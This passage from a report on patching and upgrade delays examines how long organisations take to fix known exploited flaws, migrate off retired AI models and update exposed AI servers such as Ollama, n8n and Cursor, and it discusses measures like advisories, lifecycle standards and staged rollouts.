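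Qualys's customers had about 80 million cases open at 28 days in 2024 and 184 million in 2025. If they had left the same 27% open as in 2024, the 2025 backlog would have been 142 million. The larger number of cases therefore explains about 60% of the increase, and a lower rate of fixing explains the rest. The two causes are probably connected, since people with longer queues take longer to reach each item.

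Some of the extra volume may come from flaws that already existed but went unrecorded. Qualys attributes the growth partly to "broader organizational coverage", and a company that starts scanning machines it used to overlook will record more flaws without being any less secure. Verizon's count of different flaws per company, which depends less on the number of machines, rose by 45%, compared with 78% for Qualys's cases.

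Part of the decline in 2025 came before CISA listed the flaws. On the day of listing, customers had not yet fixed 80% of cases in 2024 and 86% in 2025. This difference accounts for most of the eight-point rise in the share still open a week later. Customers fixed 64 million cases before listing in 2025, up from 49 million in 2024, but the total number of cases grew faster. When Qualys counted from detection instead of listing, the share open after seven days rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%.

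### Whether manual patching has reached a limit

That first-week figure has barely changed in four years. Each year, customers left 58% to 64% of cases open seven days after detection, despite new tools and pressure from regulators. Verizon suggests this might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for patching, the fastest that organisations can go with their present methods. Alex Pinto, the lead author, put it more strongly at a presentation described in IT Brew's *By the numbers*: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible."

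Four similar averages don't prove that a limit exists. Many organisations don't try to patch within a week. The Australian health agency in the previous section allowed four weeks, and a team that meets such a target has little reason to interrupt a hospital's work to finish sooner. An average for all customers is also weak evidence of what the fastest can do.

Automation can be much faster. Microsoft's automatic update service, for example, reaches most registered devices within a week. Qualys agrees that the limit applies to manual work and recommends automating more of it, but it sells products for doing so.

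Organisations also fix some flaws sooner when they consider them more dangerous. *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* (Sivesind, 2026) describes an earlier Moody's report, from May 2026, that found a median of 59 days to fix flaws used in ransomware attacks and 87 days for other KEV flaws. Flaws with no known exploitation took 107 days in the October report. The groups may involve different kinds of software, so priority might not explain the whole difference. If it explains even part, organisations have some room to fix selected flaws faster. Pinto's argument is more convincing for the whole queue than for the most urgent flaws.

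### Differences between systems, companies and sectors

The type of system seems to make the largest difference. Qualys looked separately at 52 well-known KEV flaws for which it knew when attacks began. For laptops and other end-user devices, the median time to fix a flaw was consistently under 14 days. For servers, network equipment and backup systems, it was often several months:

| Product | Median time to fix one flaw |
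|---|---|
| Veeam backup software | 116 days |
| Oracle WebLogic application server | 125 days |
| F5 network equipment | 231 days |
| Cisco IOS XE network software | 232 days |

Qualys attributes the difference to restrictions on downtime, fixed maintenance windows and updates that staff install by hand. This also helps explain why Moody's medians are so long, because the systems visible from the internet are mostly servers and network equipment.

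Attackers had used 29 of the 52 flaws by the day of disclosure. In about 17 of the other 23 cases, they struck before the average organisation had patched. This is a harsh test because it compares the average organisation with the first attack anywhere, which may have reached very few victims. Qualys also warns that these flaws may be more prominent than most.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that development tools had the highest share of affected machines still unpatched, followed by virtualisation software (which runs several virtual computers on one machine) and tools for managing computers remotely. The share was above 50% in nearly every product category, which seems hard to reconcile with Qualys's finding that customers eventually closed 91% of the 2025 cases.

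Different ways of averaging could explain much of the gap. Suppose a company patches a browser flaw on 950 of 1,000 laptops and a flaw in a development tool on 3 of 10 servers. About 6% of all affected machines remain unpatched. But if the two flaws count equally, the average unpatched rate is 37.5%, halfway between 5% for the browser and 70% for the tool. Qualys's totals give most weight to software that is installed on millions of machines and that companies often update automatically.

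Large companies are more likely to have old flaws somewhere on their networks. Moody's May report covered about 9,500 organisations that issue debt. Of the tenth with the most internet-facing systems, 78% had old, unpatched KEV flaws, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest. As in Chainguard's survey, the number of systems alone could explain the gap, so these figures don't show that large companies patch more slowly. Having about 20 times as many systems would be enough to produce the difference. For companies outside finance, the number of systems predicted these flaws much better than revenue did.

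Sectors can likewise have many flaws without being slow to fix them. In *The Vulnerability Velocity*, Sivesind (2026) reports that more than 60% of organisations in education and telecommunications often had a KEV flaw visible from outside. Software companies also had many, but were among the fastest to fix them. Utilities, manufacturers and oil and gas companies had fewer visible flaws but took longer to fix them, because they have to fit updates around the maintenance of physical equipment. Sivesind also lists healthcare, education and public finance among the slower sectors, and technology and telecommunications among the faster ones.

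Delays also vary by country. In Japan, 85% of companies outside finance had KEV flaws that had been open for more than 45 days, compared with 41% of financial companies. Moody's blames older systems that are hard to modernise. Australia and New Zealand had the lowest rates, which Moody's attributes to close coordination by regulators and the national cybersecurity agency. That may be right, but a comparison between countries can't separate the effect of regulation from differences in industries and equipment.

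### What the figures leave out

The organisations in these datasets are not a random sample. Those in Verizon's and Qualys's data have vulnerability scanners, so they probably manage security better than organisations that don't look for flaws. Those in Moody's sample borrow on financial markets, which few small businesses do. Results across all organisations could therefore be worse. Scanners also miss flaws on machines they aren't connected to.

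A company may have protected an unpatched machine with other security controls. Verizon acknowledges that organisations may have good reasons to patch only some of their machines. The medians don't show how many of the unpatched machines an attacker could exploit.

The figures also predate the AI-assisted attacks of summer and autumn 2026. Verizon's breach data end in October 2025 and Moody's remediation data in February 2026, and Moody's warns that remediation times may have changed since then. The workload has certainly grown, with Microsoft setting a new record for the number of security fixes in each of three consecutive monthly releases in 2026, according to Poireault.

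None of these sources measures how long customers keep using an old AI model. Verizon counted only flaws with a CVE, which excludes most weaknesses in a model's behaviour. Flaws in AI software such as Langflow can appear in the data, but the published medians combine them with flaws in browsers, operating systems and network equipment.

For hosted models, a closer comparison is how quickly companies change other security settings. Verizon reports that companies providing services to other businesses took about a month to correct half of the cloud accounts that lacked properly configured multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, they took almost eight months. Security changes can therefore take a long time even when there is no software to install.

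## How long users of AI models and AI software take to upgrade

The most detailed evidence on how quickly people replace AI models concerns models that a provider was about to shut down. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes developers made to their programs when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. For AI software, researchers can often read a server's version number over the internet. Both kinds of evidence show long delays, but neither directly measures how long customers take to adopt a safer model.

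### Replacing a retired model

Kim searched the messages that developers attach to code changes for those containing both the name of a retired model and a word such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "shutdown". The search returned 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements in the providers' official lists, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already been retired.

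Developers made 72% of the 3,933 changes after the shutdown date. But some of the changes weren't migrations. For example, a developer might only have updated a list of available models. Two people therefore independently labeled a sample of 300 changes and agreed that only 62% were migrations.

False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so 72% was too low an estimate of the share of changes made after shutdown. Of every 100 matched changes, 28 came before shutdown and 72 after. If, for example, 40% of the earlier changes and 70% of the later ones were genuine, about 11 and 50 genuine changes would remain, and the later share would be 50 out of 61, or 82%. Kim's actual correction also gives 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

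The median change came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the provider's announcement. The 39-day median includes developers who changed on time, so the median for late developers was longer. Of the late changes, 27% came within a month of shutdown and 55% within three months.

A late migration doesn't always mean that the program was broken. Among the genuine late migrations, 40% repaired a fault, 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no fault, and 14% tidied up a list of models. Some developers may have stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code afterwards. Kim's summary says the late migrations came after the application had started failing, but the labels don't support that for all of them. About a third of all genuine migrations were labelled as repairs, and the true share is probably somewhat higher because developers don't always mention a fault in the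 message.

In 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had hidden the error, for instance by showing an apology as if the model had written it. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The amount of coding doesn't explain the delays. In programs that only sent prompts to a model, the median migration added six lines, and 73% of migrations were late. In programs built on a fine-tuned model, the median migration added 693 lines, and 65% were late. These shares and the next two include the false matches. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Programs that sent their requests through a layer designed for switching models were late 70% of the time, although the change was small.

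Developers may not have known about the deadline. Several learned of a retirement from an error message. Kim points out that a provider sends its warning to the account that created the access key, and that account may belong to a contractor. Testing could also account for some of the delay, since a six-line change can need weeks of checks. However, few developers recorded any testing.

Experience with model retirements didn't help projects much. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two, and they were late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones. With so few projects, the true difference between the two rates could be as large as 13 percentage points in either direction. However, the projects made their later changes sooner, at a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45.

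The two readers found that pinning to a dated snapshot directly caused the failure in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations. They agreed less often on this label than on the others, so Kim treats the figure as a minimum. Developers faced a broader version of the problem in 94% of migrations, where they had to edit the program's source code because the model's name was written there instead of in a settings file.

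### The effect of longer notice

Anthropic usually gave two to four months' notice of the retirements Kim studied, and 89% of the migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, and about 14% of the migrations from it were late. The table shows some of the retirements in between, with figures that don't include the correction for false matches.

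| Retired model or interface | Days of notice | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Using a regression on individual code changes, Kim estimated that doubling the notice period reduces the odds of a late migration by 61% to 65%. If 86% of migrations were late at 60 days' notice, about 70% would be late at 120 days.

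That estimate is less certain than it looks, because everyone who used the same model got the same notice. Hundreds of migrations away from Claude 3 Haiku therefore provide only one observation about a 60-day notice period. Kim also compared whole retirements and found a rank correlation of −0.53 between notice and lateness, where −1 would mean that longer notice always went with fewer late migrations. With 13 retirements, chance could plausibly produce a correlation that strong. The correlation weakens to about −0.3 without the Assistants API and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two retirements with about a year's notice.

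The Assistants API is also unusual because customers had to rewrite part of their program instead of just changing a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead. Long notice probably helps, but the 14% figure is a poor forecast of what would happen if Anthropic gave a year's notice for a model.

Google's retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that a firm date matters as well. With a few weeks to go, Google moved the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers made about 23 to 29 changes a week from February to July, with no rush before either date or after the shutdown. By contrast, in the week after Anthropic shut down each of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, developers made 25 times as many changes as the earlier weekly average.

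Reducing late migrations does not necessarily improve security, because a customer who misses the shutdown has a broken application rather than a vulnerable one. A customer who keeps using the old model for 11 months of a one-year notice period migrates on time but is exposed for much longer than one whose model is shut down after 60 days.

### What the retirement data leave out

Kim's data leaves out some customers, so the 82% is not the share of all customers who upgrade late. Kim excluded changes made more than 30 days before the announcement, so someone who upgrades soon after every release would never appear, which makes late upgrading look more common than it is. Abandoned projects are mostly missing too, because their owners never made a change for Kim to find, and this makes late upgrading look less common.

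The study also covers only public code. A company with paying customers has more to lose from an outage than a hobbyist does. For example, Casey and colleagues describe a yearly cycle at Verint that always includes finding a replacement before the old model is retired. Such a company may never miss a retirement deadline, but if it upgrades only when forced to, it still runs each model for about a year.

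None of the retirements was a response to a security problem. Customers might react faster to a warning that attackers can manipulate their model than to a shutdown notice. They might also react more slowly, because nothing stops working if they ignore the warning. A slower reaction seems more likely for the developers in Kim's sample, many of whom did nothing even when their program was certain to fail.

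### Security fixes in language-model projects

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the public code of 52 open-source language models. They measured how long maintainers took to adopt the fixed version of a third-party package after its release. The median was 11 days, and the longest was 502 days.

The survival curve falls steeply at first and flattens after about 100 days. It covers only the 79 updates that maintainers made, so, like Verizon's and Qualys's medians, it leaves out fixes that nobody adopted. If maintainers had ignored another 79 updates, the median would be at least 502 days instead of 11.

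Maintainers appear to have missed many fixes. Liu and colleagues found security-related changes in only 9 of the 52 projects, most of them in the most popular projects. Maintainers of the other 43 may have updated some components without mentioning security. But of the 33 projects that listed the component versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

That last result overstates the problem in one respect. A project can specify an exact version of a component or allow any version in a range. Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it was, although a new installation would normally use the newest version allowed. They found a known flaw in 28.5% of the ranges and 19.8% of the exact versions. The 19.8% is better evidence of delay, because anyone who installs the exact version specified gets the flaw. For example, the StarCoder project specified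 exact versions of two components, both with known flaws.

Even a quick update protects only people who download the project afterwards. People with older copies have to update them too, and the 11 days do not include the time they take to do so.

### Outdated AI servers on the internet

In April 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues used a search engine for internet-connected machines to find 320,102 AI services that outsiders could reach (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). Almost half were copies of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer.

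That number is sometimes useful for showing how many AI services are open to the internet, but it provides little information about upgrades. Hou and colleagues mention outdated versions only for the general web servers, such as nginx and Apache, that run in front of some AI programs. Even those servers may have been patched, because Linux distributors often add security fixes to an old release without changing its main version number. Only 9 of the 384 sampled Ollama servers answered a request for their version.

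In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the problem by comparing the version numbers of 63,243 responding AI services with lists of known flaws. By this method, 45.6% had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Those services averaged between four and five such flaws each, so a single missed update is unlikely to explain most cases.

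The vulnerable share differed greatly between programs. It was 84% for RAGFlow, which lets a model search a company's documents, 76% for the chat interface Open WebUI, 55% for the application builder Dify and 9% for Gradio, a tool for building demonstrations. These percentages don't show which users update fastest, because when somebody discovers a flaw in every existing version of a program, nearly all its users count as vulnerable the next day, however careful they are. Wang and colleagues also did not try to exploit the flaws, so some servers counted as vulnerable could have had other protection.

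For Ollama, three sources give very different impressions of how outdated the servers are:

| Source | Test | Servers that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No known remotely exploitable flaw | 68% of 8,103 |
| LeakIX | No longer open to one flaw from 2024 | About 8% of 12,269 |
| Malware Patrol | Latest stable version | About 93% of 4,400 |

The last two rows come from LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) and an undated article by the security company Malware Patrol. Malware Patrol's test is the strictest, and a server can fail it without being in danger because many new releases fix no security flaw. LeakIX's test is the easiest to pass. The roughly 1,000 servers that failed it in February 2026 had gone more than a year without a fix for a flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine, and a common hacking tool included a ready-made attack. LeakIX runs a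 search engine for exposed systems and Malware Patrol sells data on threats, so both benefit from attention to the problem.

Some Ollama users had little reason to think an update was urgent. On 25 February 2026, the developers released version 0.17.1, which fixed a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the release notes did not describe this as a security fix. A Borecraft bulletin of 10 May says the flaw received its CVE identifier on 28 April, so scanners had no entry to check for during the first 62 days. Borecraft also says servers still running a 2025 version were common, but gives no figure.

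Measuring how long servers stay out of date requires scanning the same machines repeatedly, because a single scan can't show how long a server has been out of date or whether its owner will update it the next day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes one such project, run with the scanning company Censys, that observed 175,000 Ollama machines over 293 days. A core of 23,000 machines produced most of the activity. Recording the Ollama version on those 23,000 machines at each scan would yield a survival curve for updates, at least for machines open to the internet.

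### Unpatched n8n servers over three months

The closest thing to an upgrade curve for AI software comes from n8n, a program that companies use to connect AI models with e-mail, databases and other services. The first of two serious flaws, CVE-2025-68613, was announced on 19 December 2025 and let a logged-in user run code on the server. The second, CVE-2026-21858, nicknamed Ni8mare, became public in January 2026 and removed the need to log in. Version 1.121.0, released in November 2025, already contained the fix for Ni8mare.

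Censys, VulnCheck and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet, each counted the servers that remained vulnerable. heise online's *n8n* and TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* report Shadowserver's counts. Censys published its own count, and Baines gives VulnCheck's in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*.

| Scanner | Flaw | Time of count | Vulnerable servers |
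|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver | Ni8mare | Early 2026 | Nearly 60,000 |
| Censys | Ni8mare | Around disclosure | 26,512 |
| Shadowserver | Ni8mare | Early February 2026 | 24,607 |
| VulnCheck | CVE-2025-68613 | 17 March 2026 | More than 14,000 |

Only the two Shadowserver counts in the table are directly comparable, and they show a fall of almost 60% in vulnerable servers within weeks. Censys found fewer than half as many vulnerable servers as Shadowserver's first count, but it used a different method, so the difference may not reflect a real improvement.

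Some of the servers that disappeared from the count were not patched. Their owners may have put them behind a firewall, which also protects them from outsiders, switched them off, or moved them to a new address. The drop in the count is therefore a better measure of the decline in reachable targets than of the speed of upgrading.

The security company Intel 471 counted 71,537 n8n servers, running any version, on the internet on 16 March. That count and VulnCheck's figure from the next day suggest that about 20% were still open to CVE-2025-68613 three months after the announcement. Qualys found a similar rate for software in general, with 21% of cases still open 91 days after CISA listed a flaw. The comparison is rough, because the two n8n figures come from different scanners and the n8n period starts with the developers' announcement rather than CISA's listing. CISA did not list this flaw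 until 11 March, about two months after attacks began. The similar rates give no sign that users of this AI tool were much faster or slower to upgrade than users of other software.

Owners who updated their n8n servers promptly in January and then stopped were vulnerable again within weeks. Researchers found a way around the first fix for CVE-2025-68613, so owners who had installed it needed another update. Engelberg and Ouzan found Langflow users in a similar position, still vulnerable on version 1.8.2. At the end of February, n8n's developers disclosed more flaws, three of them critical. One security firm counted over 50,000 servers that might be open to one of these flaws, about twice as many as Shadowserver had found open to Ni8mare at the start of the month.

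Published scans count the Langflow servers on the internet but not the share that lack a fix. Censys found about 7,000 when the flaw CVE-2026-5027 became public in 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027*. Hou and colleagues counted 6,077 services running vLLM, a program for serving AI models, but did not determine their versions.

### Cursor and Windsurf

Users of the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf could install every update on the day it came out and still be months behind on security fixes. Both companies built their editors from a copy of Microsoft's VS Code, which in turn contains Google's browser engine Chromium. When Google repairs a flaw in Chromium, a fix has to pass through several hands:

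1. The developers of Electron, a kit for building desktop programs from web technology, add the repaired Chromium to a new release.
2. Microsoft moves VS Code to that release.
3. Cursor and Windsurf bring the change into their own copies.
4. The user installs the new version of the editor.

The delay arose at the third step. According to OX Security, in late summer 2025 both editors used a version of VS Code four releases old and a version of Chromium six major releases old. Microsoft had kept Chromium current in VS Code itself. That old version of Chromium had at least 80 known flaws, four of which were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

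By October the number of known flaws had risen to at least 94, according to OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten*. The editors' last Chromium update dated from 21 March, 205 days before OX Security contacted the two companies on 12 October. If the flaws became public at a steady rate over that period, users had been exposed to each one for over three months on average. A customer who normally took a week to install updates could have shortened that exposure by only a week by acting faster. A company that tracked its developers' versions of Cursor could have found that all of them had the newest one and still been exposed to the same flaws.

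To show that the problem was real, OX Security used CVE-2025-7656, a flaw that Google had already fixed. Its researchers made a link that made the editor open a web page, and the page crashed the editor. The attack worked on the newest releases of Cursor and Windsurf but not on the current VS Code.

Cursor replied that it considered "self-DOS to be out of scope", meaning it did not treat users crashing their own editor as a security problem. Windsurf had not replied when OX Security published its results. Cursor's reply is reasonable for a crash alone, but it doesn't address the age of the browser engine. The same kind of memory error can sometimes let an attacker run code, although OX Security did not demonstrate this.

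OX Security, which sells security tools for software developers, calls all 94 flaws exploitable. In an earlier article, the company said more cautiously that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop program. OX Security tested one of the flaws, so the number that attackers could have used in these editors is somewhere between one and 94. The count covers only the October 2025 releases. A single update of the browser engine could have removed most of the flaws, but new ones would have accumulated without further updates.

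### Measurements that are still missing

None of these studies measures how long customers take to switch to a more attack-resistant model after its release. Measuring that would require a survival curve for each new version, starting on its release date and including customers who never switch. Kim's study starts when a model's retirement is announced, which may be many months after a better model becomes available.

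Request logs could provide such a curve, because every request to a hosted model specifies which model to use. Model developers, cloud platforms, routing services such as OpenRouter and companies that monitor AI applications all have such logs, but each has a commercial interest in the result. A developer promoting a new model would like to report fast adoption, and a company that sells migration tools would benefit from evidence that customers are slow to upgrade. Customers of a routing service also probably switch models more readily than average, since easy switching is one reason to use such a service.

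The measured upgrade rate could differ greatly depending on whether it counts requests or customers. Suppose one large customer sends 90% of all requests for a model and 99 small customers send the rest. If only the large customer upgrades in the first week, 90% of requests go to the new version while 99% of customers still use the old one. A provider could truthfully publish either figure. For security, the number of customers usually matters more, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable application to steal that customer's data.

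Upgrades to self-hosted models are harder to track because no provider sees the requests. Researchers could start with Ollama, since about three-quarters of the servers Hou and colleagues sampled gave a list of their installed models to anyone who asked. Repeated scans could show how long owners keep an old model after its developer publishes a better one. The scans would miss every server behind a company firewall, and an owner who added a new model but kept the old one would appear not to have upgraded.

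It is also unknown whether a security warning makes customers change models faster. A provider could find out by telling a randomly chosen half of its customers how much better the new version resists attacks, and sending the other half an ordinary release announcement. Comparing the two groups' survival curves would separate the effect of the warning from other reasons for upgrading.

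## Ways to shorten the delay or protect systems during it

Upgrades are late for several reasons, so no single measure prevents all delays. A clearer warning helps a developer who didn't know about a fix, but not a team waiting for permission to restart a server. Vendors can make fixes easier to notice and adopt. Customers can prepare to install them quickly and limit what an attacker could do in the meantime. Researchers have directly tested few of these measures, so most of the evidence for them comes from studies of why upgrades are late.

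### Separate security fixes

Customers have less reason to wait if the vendor changes only what is needed to fix the weakness and releases the fix separately from new features. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require separate releases where technically feasible.

Microsoft's Foundry service runs models from OpenAI and other developers. Once a model is generally available, Microsoft keeps its weights and interface fixed and applies security patches only to the software that runs it. These patches don't affect the model's outputs, so customers have no reason to retest their applications, but they also don't fix weaknesses in the model's own behaviour.

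Releasing a fix separately also makes patch diffing easier, because an attacker has fewer changes to look through. Customers who install the fix promptly benefit, but those who still wait may be worse off than if the vendor had bundled it with other changes.

### Support for older versions

A vendor can also copy a fix into older versions, so that customers can keep the version they have tested. But in March 2026, Langflow's working fix was in version 1.9.0, and users on 1.8 had to move to the new release line to get it.

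The cost rises with each version a vendor supports. A vendor that fixes 12 serious flaws a year in three versions has to prepare and test 36 patches. Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced by Prighter, lets a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions fix only the latest, provided users of the older ones have access to it. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, which helps customers who update late find old patches but doesn't require manufacturers to write new ones.

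The idea largely fails for AI models, because retraining an old model to resist a new attack would create a new model that customers would have to test. Developers are also supporting models for less time. According to trackers cited by Kim, a hosted model lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

### Advisories and warnings

Weaknesses in a model's behaviour seldom get a CVE, so a developer could publish its own advisory. This would name the affected versions, give attack success rates for the old and new versions on the same test, and explain what to do before switching. An advisory for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, for example, could have included Gray Swan's results. Security teams could use this information to prioritise the upgrade against other urgent work.

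Such an advisory would also tell attackers which version is easier to manipulate. A harder problem is deciding which differences between versions warrant an advisory. Every new model is somewhat better or worse than its predecessor at resisting some attack, and customers would soon ignore advisories if a developer issued one for every difference.

A warning also has to reach whoever maintains the program, and an e-mail to the account holder may not. Microsoft's customers can also have retirement notices sent by text message or directly to another program, such as the one that manages a team's tasks.

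A provider could also put the warning in every API response, using the Deprecation and Sunset headers that internet standards already define. The warning would reach every program that still uses the old model, but a person would see it only if someone had written code to check for the header and send an alert. Many developers probably haven't written that code, given that Kim found programs that hid even complete failures.

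Short, scheduled interruptions before retirement would be harder to miss. Kim's data give this some support, since a rush of changes followed each of three of Anthropic's shutdowns. But a ten-minute interruption could do real harm in a hospital, and it would also disrupt customers who had already planned their migration.

### Support dates that programs can read

In March 2026, a Microsoft customer found two retirement dates for what seemed to be one model and asked on a support forum which was correct (Lu, 2026). Six days later, a moderator explained that GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat are different models. A program that looks up retirement dates by exact model name can avoid this mistake, and it can run every night to check all the models a company uses.

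Microsoft offers such a lookup, but it uses "deprecated" differently from Microsoft's documentation. In the documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers. In the data that programs receive, "Deprecated" means that the model has already stopped working, and "Deprecating" is the earlier stage. A script that checks only for "Deprecated" would therefore send its warning too late. The retirement date can also depend on how the customer has deployed the model. Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from its Standard deployment type on 31 March 2026, while its general schedule gives 1 October.

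A shared format would spare customers from learning each vendor's terms. OpenEoX is an attempt to create one. OASIS Open (2025), a standards consortium, announced a white paper on it with support from Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and other companies. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, list the four dates it records for each product:

- **General availability:** the product's first release.
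- **End of sales:** the last day on which customers can buy it from the vendor.
- **End of security support:** the day after which the vendor provides no more security patches.
- **End of life:** the end of all support and maintenance.

Between the last two dates, customers may still get help from the vendor but no new security fixes. Anthropic's "legacy" models are in a similar position. If a hosted model's weights never change after release, a strict record would show that security support for the weights ended on the day of release.

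OpenEoX is not finished. In April 2026, Hagen asked the committee in *Motion for #176* to prepare a first draft of the core specification for publication. A related standard, Common Lifecycle Enumeration, is complete and records single events, such as a version reaching its end of life or a project changing its name. It might suit cases like Google redirecting traffic from one Gemini model to another. McConnell, in *A Well-Known URI for Software Lifecycle Status*, proposes that every vendor publish support data at the same path on its website so that scanners can find it.

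OpenEoX's designers began with software and hardware, but ChannelE2E notes that they could extend it to AI models. It would help customers who miss deadlines because they don't know about them. It would not show whether the next version is safer, and it depends on vendors publishing correct dates and keeping to them.

### The FINOS guidance on pinning

FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* is guidance for financial institutions from a foundation that supports open-source projects in finance. FINOS recommends pinning so that a company can test and approve each new version before using it, and adds that pinning is "not about indefinitely avoiding model upgrades". It advises companies to seek these commitments from suppliers, in the contract where possible:

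- clear version numbers, with notes on known problems and likely changes in behaviour;
- advance notice of new versions and retirements, and security advisories for particular versions;
- the ability to choose a version and keep it for a reasonable period, without forced updates;
- a way to test a new version on the company's own cases before switching;
- information about the supplier's tests, and a way to report regressions.

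Anthropic and OpenAI already meet parts of this list by offering fixed versions and publishing notice periods, but Google's redirections are the kind of forced update that FINOS wants companies to rule out. Most customers are too small to negotiate a contract with a large developer, but they can use the list to choose between suppliers.

FINOS tells companies to watch for newly discovered weaknesses in a pinned model version but sets no limit on how long they may keep it. A bank could follow every recommendation and still run the same model until the provider retires it. To prevent this, the bank could require the model's internal owner, within 30 days of a successor's release, to either schedule the upgrade or record a reason for waiting and a date for the next review.

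### Inventories, settings files and automatic tests

*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends a central inventory that lists each application's owner, importance, model version, interface version, upgrade setting, retirement date and fallback. This helps when a system has been forgotten or nobody is responsible for a fix. FINOS also advises logging which version produced each answer, so that a company can compare the versions it runs with those it has approved. Neither record shows old components inside a vendor's product, such as the browser engine in Cursor, so customers have to ask the vendor for a list of components.

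Companies can also keep model names in a settings file instead of the program's source code. This would have saved work in most of the migrations Kim studied, but perhaps not much time, because programs with a layer for switching models were late almost as often as those that only sent prompts to a model. The larger benefit is probably that a team can return to the old model in minutes if the new one fails.

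Automatic tests address a longer part of the delay. A company can set its test cases to run on a new version the day it appears, using the comparison procedure described earlier, so that nobody has to decide to start testing. Nagvekar advises including inputs that test safety, and warns that risk is highest when the model and the interface version change together. According to The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026), most teams have no set of test cases. Writing the first hundred would shorten the delay for these teams more than any new tool would.

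### Staged rollout and a tested way back

In a staged rollout, the team moves a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for problems, and increases the share in steps. This limits the harm from faults that the tests missed, which makes it easier to begin the upgrade before the tests are perfect.

Suppose an application handles 20,000 requests a day and the new version fails on 1 request in 200. If the team moves 5% of traffic to the new version, it should see about five failures on the first day instead of 100, with a 99% chance of seeing at least one. A fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed, because it has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the day's 1,000 requests. The team must also be able to recognise a failure, since a wrong answer doesn't raise an error.

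During a staged rollout, traffic still on the old version stays exposed. If 5% of traffic moves on the first day, 25% on the second, 50% on the third and everything on the fourth, traffic stays exposed for an average of 2.2 extra days (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.50). If the team assigns each request at random and half have moved, an attacker who tries five times has a 97% chance of reaching the old version at least once. Assigning whole customers instead gives half of them the new version's full protection. For a security upgrade, it is better to move the most exposed customers or applications early, once a small trial has gone well.

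The team also has to test exactly what it will release. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) recommends locking users to their current version before creating a new candidate, and moving them to the candidate only after someone has approved it.

The team needs a way to return to the old version if the new one fails, and FINOS recommends testing that process in advance. On Foundry, customers can create a second deployment beside the old one and move traffic gradually, which keeps the old one available. Before they delete it, Microsoft's *Working with models* recommends checking that it has received no requests in the five to ten minutes after the move. That is too short to catch a program that runs once a month. Returning to the old version also restores its weakness, so the team should keep any temporary protection until it is sure it won't need to go back.

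### Microsoft's automatic-upgrade settings

Foundry gives customers three settings for most deployments that share capacity with other customers.

| Setting | When the version changes | At retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | Within two weeks of Microsoft choosing a new default | The deployment uses the current default |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | Only at retirement | The deployment moves to the current default |
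| NoAutoUpgrade | Never | Calls fail |

A deployment with no setting behaves as described in the second row. Generally available models normally retire 18 months after launch, so if a more resistant version appears six months after launch, a customer who has never chosen a setting could go without it for a year. The first setting upgrades a deployment when Microsoft changes the default version, which Microsoft announces at least two weeks ahead. That change may come well after a safer model is released, so even this setting can leave a long gap.

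Waiting for a model's retirement before upgrading can bring the largest change. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved Standard deployments, which are regional, to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 in that deployment type, so customers could have tested the model through a global deployment but not in the form they were about to receive.

The settings also don't cover every deployment. Customers who reserve capacity must do the migration themselves. Microsoft doesn't upgrade deployments in its government cloud if the new model isn't available in the same region and deployment type. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* found that the schedule listed replacements for only nine of the 29 models. Fifteen of the 29 were generally available, so at least six of those had no replacement listed less than two months before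 retirement.

Software that enforces cloud settings can also interfere with automatic upgrades. Turbot, which sells such software, warns that its version control and Microsoft's upgrader will keep undoing each other's changes unless the customer chooses NoAutoUpgrade.

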